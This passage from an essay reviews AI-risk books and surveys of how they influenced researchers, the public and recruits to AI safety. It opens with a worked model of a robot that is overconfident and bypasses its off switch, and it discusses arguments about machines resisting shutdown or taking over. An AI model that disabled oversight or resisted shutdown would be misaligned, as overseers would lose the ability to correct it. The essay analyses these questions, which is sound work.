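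But people make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the person makes the right choice, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is now worth 10q − 4. If the person is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still better than acting. At 50% it is worth only 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the person. The break-even point is 60%, which is also how confident the robot was that the action was good. More generally, if the robot's confidence is p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p + q − 1), so asking is better only when q is greater than p. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to someone it considers more likely to be right than itself.

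People should sometimes want a machine to keep running when someone presses its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris a similar case, in which a car probably shouldn't disengage its autopilot because a driver reaching for a drink knocked the button with an elbow.

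Overconfidence is more worrying. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, and the person is right 95% of the time. By the robot's calculation, acting is worth 9.8 and asking 9.4, so it acts. If the real odds are still 60 to 40, acting is worth 2 and asking would have been worth 5.5, so the robot has bypassed the switch in the kind of case it was meant for. Ryan Carey, whose paper Shah summarised alongside the book, objected that an off switch is a last resort and shouldn't depend on the machine having the right beliefs. Yudkowsky made the related point that a machine that goes on learning will eventually have nothing more to learn from people, and from then on will behave as if it had a fixed goal.

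Shah thought both objections mattered only if the machine had learned the wrong thing, since one that had learned correctly would know that people don't want to die. Russell's answer is that the machine should never completely rule out any hypothesis about human preferences. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and it isn't clear how such a machine would handle preferences that change. Shah also complained that *Human Compatible* gives the impression that getting the objective right is nearly the whole problem, which leaves out goals that arise during training, such as the love of trees in Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures.

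Russell did address the problem of people wanting different things, the subject of Christian's abandoned tenth chapter, but he didn't solve it. A machine that serves only its owner, Harriet, might delay Ivan so that she isn't the one who is late for their meeting. A machine that serves everyone equally would leave for Somalia, where people need more help, so nobody would buy one.

Companies have since adopted part of Russell's programme by learning a reward from people's choices. But they usually treat that reward as settled when they train a model on it, so they lose much of the uncertainty that kept the robot from disabling its off switch.

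### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the books of 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the outline of Bostrom's argument but drop most of the hedging. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They reason that developers grow their systems through training and can't choose what the systems end up wanting, and that almost anything a superintelligence might want would give it no reason to keep people alive. So they want development to stop at once, according to Penguin's page for the book, which describes superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb".

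Huntington (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a family medicine journal, wrote that the book relies on storytelling, analogies and fables and does not address current AI. This is nearly the reverse of Christian's approach. Brobin (2026), who also reviewed the book, had expected a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why advanced ones could be dangerous. According to the book's Wikipedia article, *Publishers Weekly* took the warning seriously but found some parables weaker than others and very few opposing views. Some readers accept most of the argument but think the title should include "probably".

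They have a point. If each of Bostrom's three premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%. But anyone who believed in a 51% chance of extinction, or even 10%, would have a strong reason to want a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to prove more than their policy requires, which makes it easy for critics to attack their certainty and ignore the risk. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is true.

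Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* has probably received the most attention of the 2026 books, with coverage in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* and NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). Roose is a technology journalist, and his method is close to Christian's. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, he conducted more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But he writes about the race between the companies and the executives who have argued for a decade about whether the technology they are building might kill everyone, while Christian is more interested in experiments and their results.

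Lovely's *Obsolete*, also a 2026 book, covers the same race and how to stop it. Like Christian, Lovely rejects the idea that people must choose between addressing existing harms and existential ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the only recent author whose standing in the field clearly matches Russell's. His *Smarter Than Us* (Penguin Random House), written with Patchen Barss, explains why machines may soon surpass people and what people can still do about it.

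### What reporting can and can't establish

One machine learning practitioner, reviewing *The Alignment Problem* on an online forum for alignment research, wanted to dislike the book but ended up calling it fantastic. Having heard too many shaky arguments about AI risk, the reviewer expected more abstract claims cut off from technical reality and looked for mistakes. Most of the book turned out to be about ideas that had passed practical tests. When Christian seemed to have left something out, it tended to appear a few pages later. For instance, the reviewer thought the chapter on shaping overlooked the way people lead by example, then found a whole chapter on imitation.

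The best argument for reporting is that experts can check it. If a machine learning researcher finds that Christian has described the bicycle or backflip experiments correctly, they have some reason to trust him on less familiar topics. No one can check a fable about superintelligence that way. Readers can also learn from Christian's book without first accepting a forecast. And because most of the people in his stories are working researchers, concern about AI starts to look like a normal part of the job.

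But the same reviewer also set out the standard argument for catastrophe and rejected one of its steps, arguing that a machine could be superintelligent without trying to optimise the whole world. The reviewer thought Christian had stated the problem well and had covered the difficulty of switching off a machine that treats human interference as an obstacle, but had not shown that anyone would build such a machine.

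Christian's wish to retire the paperclip maximiser in favour of real failures has the same weakness. The bicycle that rode in circles doesn't show that a machine would gather resources or resist its designers, which the paperclip story was also meant to illustrate, because the bicycle program could do neither. The story is easier to replace now than when Christian spoke, since CBS News opened its piece on Roose with a "barrage of reports" of AI agents defying the people who made them. But none of those agents has come near taking over the world, and there are still only arguments that one would.

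Christian knew that some people found those arguments much more alarming than he did. Wiblin associated MIRI with the views that AI may improve very suddenly, that it could transform the world almost at once, and that nobody can make current methods safe as systems become more powerful. Christian said he didn't share any of these views. He still wanted MIRI to have more money and people, because the stakes were so high and he thought the field needed "a kind of a portfolio strategy". He said this a few months after MIRI had announced that its main line of research hadn't worked out.

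He had a similar answer for people who doubted that advanced AI was coming. If they were right, he told Wiblin and Harris, society would have wasted "a few tens of millions of dollars" on an insurance policy. This is a good argument, and it explains how he could leave the central claim about catastrophe without a full defence. To get a few hundred more people to work on a problem, it's enough to show that the problem is real and might become very serious, and Christian's stories do that well.

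The argument doesn't extend to the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would cost vastly more than tens of millions of dollars and stop most of the other bets in Christian's portfolio. Anyone deciding whether to support a halt has to form a view on the premises Christian avoided, and will need to read Bostrom and his critics to do so.

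## Did it win over researchers, reach the public or bring people into the field?

Researchers, journalists and at least one chief executive praised *The Alignment Problem*, but there is much less evidence that it changed anyone's mind or led anyone to change jobs. Better evidence about other books and shorter texts suggests that machine learning researchers like Christian's kind of writing, though it may not worry them much. It also suggests that books mostly recruit people who are already interested.

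### Researchers

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, reviewed the book favourably in *Nature* in 2021. Christian's page for the book quotes the journal: "Meticulously researched and superbly written". It also has praise from both camps he wanted to bring together. Cathy O'Neil wrote that he "masterfully surveys" the fairness community, and Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, admired the book too.

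An author picks the quotations for a page like that, and these three people were worried about AI long before they read Christian. Their praise suggests that he described their work accurately, but it doesn't show that he won over a sceptic. The practitioner who wanted to dislike the book and ended up calling it fantastic is a better example, though that reader still rejected a step in the argument for catastrophe.

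In 2022 Christian won one of the first Eric and Wendy Schmidt Awards for Excellence in Science Communication. He received it for this book, according to CHAI's *Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem" wins the Excellence in Science Communication Award* (2022). The National Academies (2022) chose 24 winners from 550 entries. Christian got one of three $20,000 awards for freelance journalists, and the $40,000 top prize in that category went to Ben Rawlence for a book about forests and climate change. The judges looked for creative work that explained science to the general public, so the award is weak evidence of what machine learning researchers thought of the book.

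Vael Gates, a social scientist who works on AI safety, and Collin Burns ran a more direct test in 2022. They chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety. Twenty-eight people took part. They rated how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Combining the answers produced this order, from most to least preferred:

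1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI*
2. Gates's talk on what researchers think about current and future AI
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman's dialogue about common arguments over alignment
5. Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
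8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Gates treated second and third place as a tie, and did the same with fourth and fifth. Christian's book wasn't included because the texts had to be short, but the participants' complaints give some idea of how they might have received it. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, appeals to fear and a focus on existential risk. Carlsmith, who came last, is a philosopher, and his talk is the closest of the eight to Bostrom's kind of argument. The experiments and interviews in Christian's book are much closer to what the participants asked for.

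Christian's main handicap would be that he wasn't a machine learning researcher, but neither was Gates, whose talk came joint second. The talk drew on interviews with about a hundred AI researchers, so the audience heard what their own colleagues thought. Christian's method was similar, and it may be the best way for an outsider to get researchers to listen. Gates might have had an advantage, since the participants probably knew who was running the survey, but they seemed happy to criticise the talk.

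The ranking may be a poor guide to persuasion. As one reader pointed out, a text that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won. Steinhardt's four posts mostly argue that larger AI systems behave in new and surprising ways, and discuss risk only in part of the last one. Researchers may like such a text because they have to accept very little to agree with it. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so they couldn't rule this out. The same concern applies to Christian's book, since most of it is about experiments that few researchers would dispute.

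*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did measure the opinions of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, before and after each read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One came from the same essay by Russell. The others were Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly overall, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

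Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for a book of nearly 500 pages. Still, the result should lower hopes that a well-chosen argument from a respected scientist will quickly persuade researchers.

By Field's figures, a third of the experts had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had heard only the name. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, Bostrom's second premise, and 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than the people in charge of them. So a popular explanation of these ideas could still teach many experts something.

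People who knew the ideas were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. That is plausible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the sample included some professional safety researchers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Since 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many may need a reason to work on the problem more than they need persuading that it exists.

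### The public

Outside the field, the book did very well for a technical subject. Ezra Klein interviewed Christian on his podcast in 2021 and called it the best book he had read on AI's "key technical and moral questions". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that year listed it among five books that had inspired him. In January 2024, *The New York Times* put it first in a list of the five best books about AI. *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024) mentions this ranking alongside the Schmidt award.

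These are endorsements by a few influential people. They probably sold copies, and a chief executive who reads about alignment may matter more than thousands of other readers. But they don't show how many people read the book or what they thought afterwards. The *Times* list came more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the public wanted books about AI and this well-reviewed one from 2020 was already available. Some of the book's later fame is therefore likely a result of the AI boom, not a cause of the interest in alignment.

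*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the public faster. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported it at number seven on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight for hardcovers. The bookseller Tattered Cover advertises it as one of the best books of 2025 according to *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*. A bestseller ranking means a book sold quickly compared with other books at the time, which can take fewer copies than people imagine. One commenter wondered what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had.

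The two books' successes are hard to compare. A weekly sales ranking measures short-term sales, while Christian's place on the 2024 list was one critic's judgement of a book that had been out for more than three years. Yudkowsky and Soares brought a blunt warning of extinction to a mass audience, which Christian never attempted. But people who buy a book may not agree with it, and the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want needs support from governments and probably voters.

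### Recruits

Books have brought some people into AI safety. Nonlinear, an organisation that supports safety work, talked to eleven researchers about how they got into the field, and three of them named *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision.

Alex Turner is the clearest case. In 2016, while at college, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Yudkowsky teaches his ideas about clear thinking. The next year, during an AI doctorate unrelated to safety, he read *Superintelligence*. It convinced him that safety was a big problem and led him to look into whether he was suited to work on it. He studied a lot of mathematics from a reading guide published by MIRI and got to know safety researchers. In 2018 he won an internship at CHAI. He changed his research topic and his supervisor, and later proved the theorems about machines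 that keep their options open.

Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after he read Bostrom, and Scott Emmons turned a general interest in research into an interest in AI safety. Casper already belonged to his university's effective altruism club, and Emmons had already read Peter Singer's ethics and material from 80,000 Hours. In all three cases, the reader had the right abilities and was already close to the community. The book gave them a particular problem to work on, and internships and mentors helped them do so.

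These eleven people are a small sample of those who stayed in the field. Nonlinear warned about survivorship bias, since nobody interviewed people who read Bostrom and found him unconvincing, or who tried to enter it and failed.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy collected more systematic data by surveying about 200 people whose careers it thought especially promising. Most were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes AI safety. They rated how much each of 34 organisations, authors, websites and groups had helped or hindered them in doing good, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that organisations got 60–70% of the credit, books, blog posts and other content got 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms got 10–20%. On a separate measure, where people could credit individuals they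 had talked to, the share for content fell to about 15%.

The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer still ranked alongside whole organisations among the most helpful influences on several measures. But Open Philanthropy found that people had most often first come across the ideas through personal contact, and that school and university classes, at about 4%, had introduced more people than Bostrom's work had. So Bostrom seems to have mattered mostly to people who had already heard of effective altruism or something like it, as with Turner. That is discouraging for a book meant to introduce newcomers to the field. Christian's hope of reaching students looks better supported, since the median respondent first met these ideas at 20.

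None of this can show how many people Christian recruited. His book came out in October 2020, when the survey was already under way, and Rose thought that most of the effects it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018. Respondents had typically taken two to four years to be noticed by the advisers who suggested them. A student who read Christian's book in its first week and decided to work on alignment would probably have appeared in a survey like this in 2022 at the earliest.

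The method also favours influences that people remember and like. Open Philanthropy told readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, because the respondents knew who was asking. And a survey of promising recruits will miss nearly everyone a book put off. That matters most for an alarming book, which might recruit a few people while making many more think the subject is silly.

Nonlinear suggested that newcomers might now do better with *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* than with *Superintelligence*, so people in the field were at least recommending Christian's book. It is unknown whether the book has brought anyone into alignment research, as *Superintelligence* did Alex Turner.

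### The author as a recruit

Brian Christian himself changed careers after writing *The Alignment Problem*. He told Wood that the book had left him with "a sense of unfinished business", because the questions he had been asking as a journalist had turned into research questions. In 2023, at 39, he began a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford. He finished in 2026 with a thesis on how to model what people want, and then became a research fellow at CHAI.

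His papers deal with reward models, the descendants of the predictor that taught the simulated robot to do backflips. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and his colleagues had ten of these models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text in a model's vocabulary, so there were about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. Some also gave very low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people, perhaps because training against offensive text had taught them to avoid the subject altogether. Christian presented this work on a central alignment technique at a leading fairness conference, a good example of the overlap between the two fields that he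 had suspected when he began the book.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where such differences come from. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on people's choices. The ten models were built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. On 27 positive versions of the question, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on 27 negative versions, such as one about the worst thing ever. One developer had used the same preference data for both models in a pair, but one ranked "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever and the other ranked "Love" first.

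The researchers then compared the underlying language models directly. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word as its answer and q is the probability that Llama does, the word's score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The second part is positive when Llama gives the word a higher chance than Gemma does. The first part keeps very rare answers from having too much effect on the score. If Gemma gives a word a 10% chance and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If Gemma gives it a one in a billion chance and Llama gives it one in a million, Llama is a thousand times as likely to use the word, but the score is only about 0.000003.

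In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than everything except a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried. When they trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, the difference between the two families was "surprisingly durable".

This complicates the story in Christian's book. In the backflip experiment, a reward model seemed to be a way to find out what people want. Christian and colleagues show that reward models also carry over values from the text they were trained on before anybody expressed a preference. A developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its performance also chooses some values, possibly without knowing it.

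Christian is a very unusual example of recruitment, though. His *Research* lists a job as a research assistant in a Berkeley cognitive science laboratory in 2007 and several later posts at the university. He also spent four years interviewing people in the field he joined. Very few readers could have had that much exposure, so his career is better evidence of how writing such a book affects the author than of how it affects readers.

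### What else made the field grow

AI alignment is a far larger field than it was in 2020, but its growth has obvious explanations other than books. ChatGPT let people see for themselves what language models could do. Field cites an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers, which found that ChatGPT's release had significantly changed their views of progress towards human-level AI. In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

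More money then came into the field. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and AI companies hired alignment researchers because they needed models that customers could use. Christian told Wood that industry had taken up the ideas over the previous four years and turned alignment from a theoretical discipline into an applied one. Someone considering a career in alignment in 2024 could find a salary, a supervisor and a working chatbot to experiment on, all of which were scarce when Turner read *Superintelligence*.

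A book could still have helped. Someone who had read Christian in 2021 would have understood why ChatGPT's training mattered, and might have been quicker to apply for the new jobs. But the book's effect is very hard to separate from the effect of the news, because its readers saw that too. To measure it, someone would need to spend several years comparing the careers of similar students who did and didn't read the book.

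### Did such books speed up AI?

A book that draws people into AI safety research can also draw people into building powerful AI. Critics say this most often about *Superintelligence*. A reader might accept that machines could transform the world and conclude that it would be best to be the first to build them.

Some of what OpenAI's founders wrote supports the charge. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI in December. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

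The dates limit how much one can blame on *Superintelligence*. When the book came out, DeepMind was four years old and already belonged to Google. Musk had invested in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it. In his email, Altman gave fear of Google as a reason to build AI, and people could have that fear without reading Bostrom. The book probably made the founders take the danger more seriously and gave them a respectable way to talk about it, but someone would probably have started a rival to Google without it.

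Ondrej Bajgar, a less famous example, told Nonlinear that he became convinced of AI's importance as a student when he read a long article on the blog *Wait But Why*, which had popularised Bostrom's ideas. Although the article described the danger of AI, it first led him to teach himself machine learning, not safety, and to work at IBM for a few years. He later attended large AI conferences and began to worry that the field was moving quickly while few people thought about the long-term effects, so he went to Oxford to work on the problem.

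Even surveys of recruits don't clearly separate work that makes AI safer from work that brings powerful AI closer. Open Philanthropy found that OpenAI scored very well among the influences that had helped people do good, largely because OpenAI's employees rated it highly and Open Philanthropy gave their answers extra weight. Those employees count as a success for the field only if their work did more to make AI safer than to bring powerful AI closer.

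The charge is weaker against Christian. His book came out years after OpenAI and DeepMind were founded, and Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI more than a year before Nadella could have read it. Nadella's admiration for the book didn't slow Microsoft down either, since the company later invested billions more.
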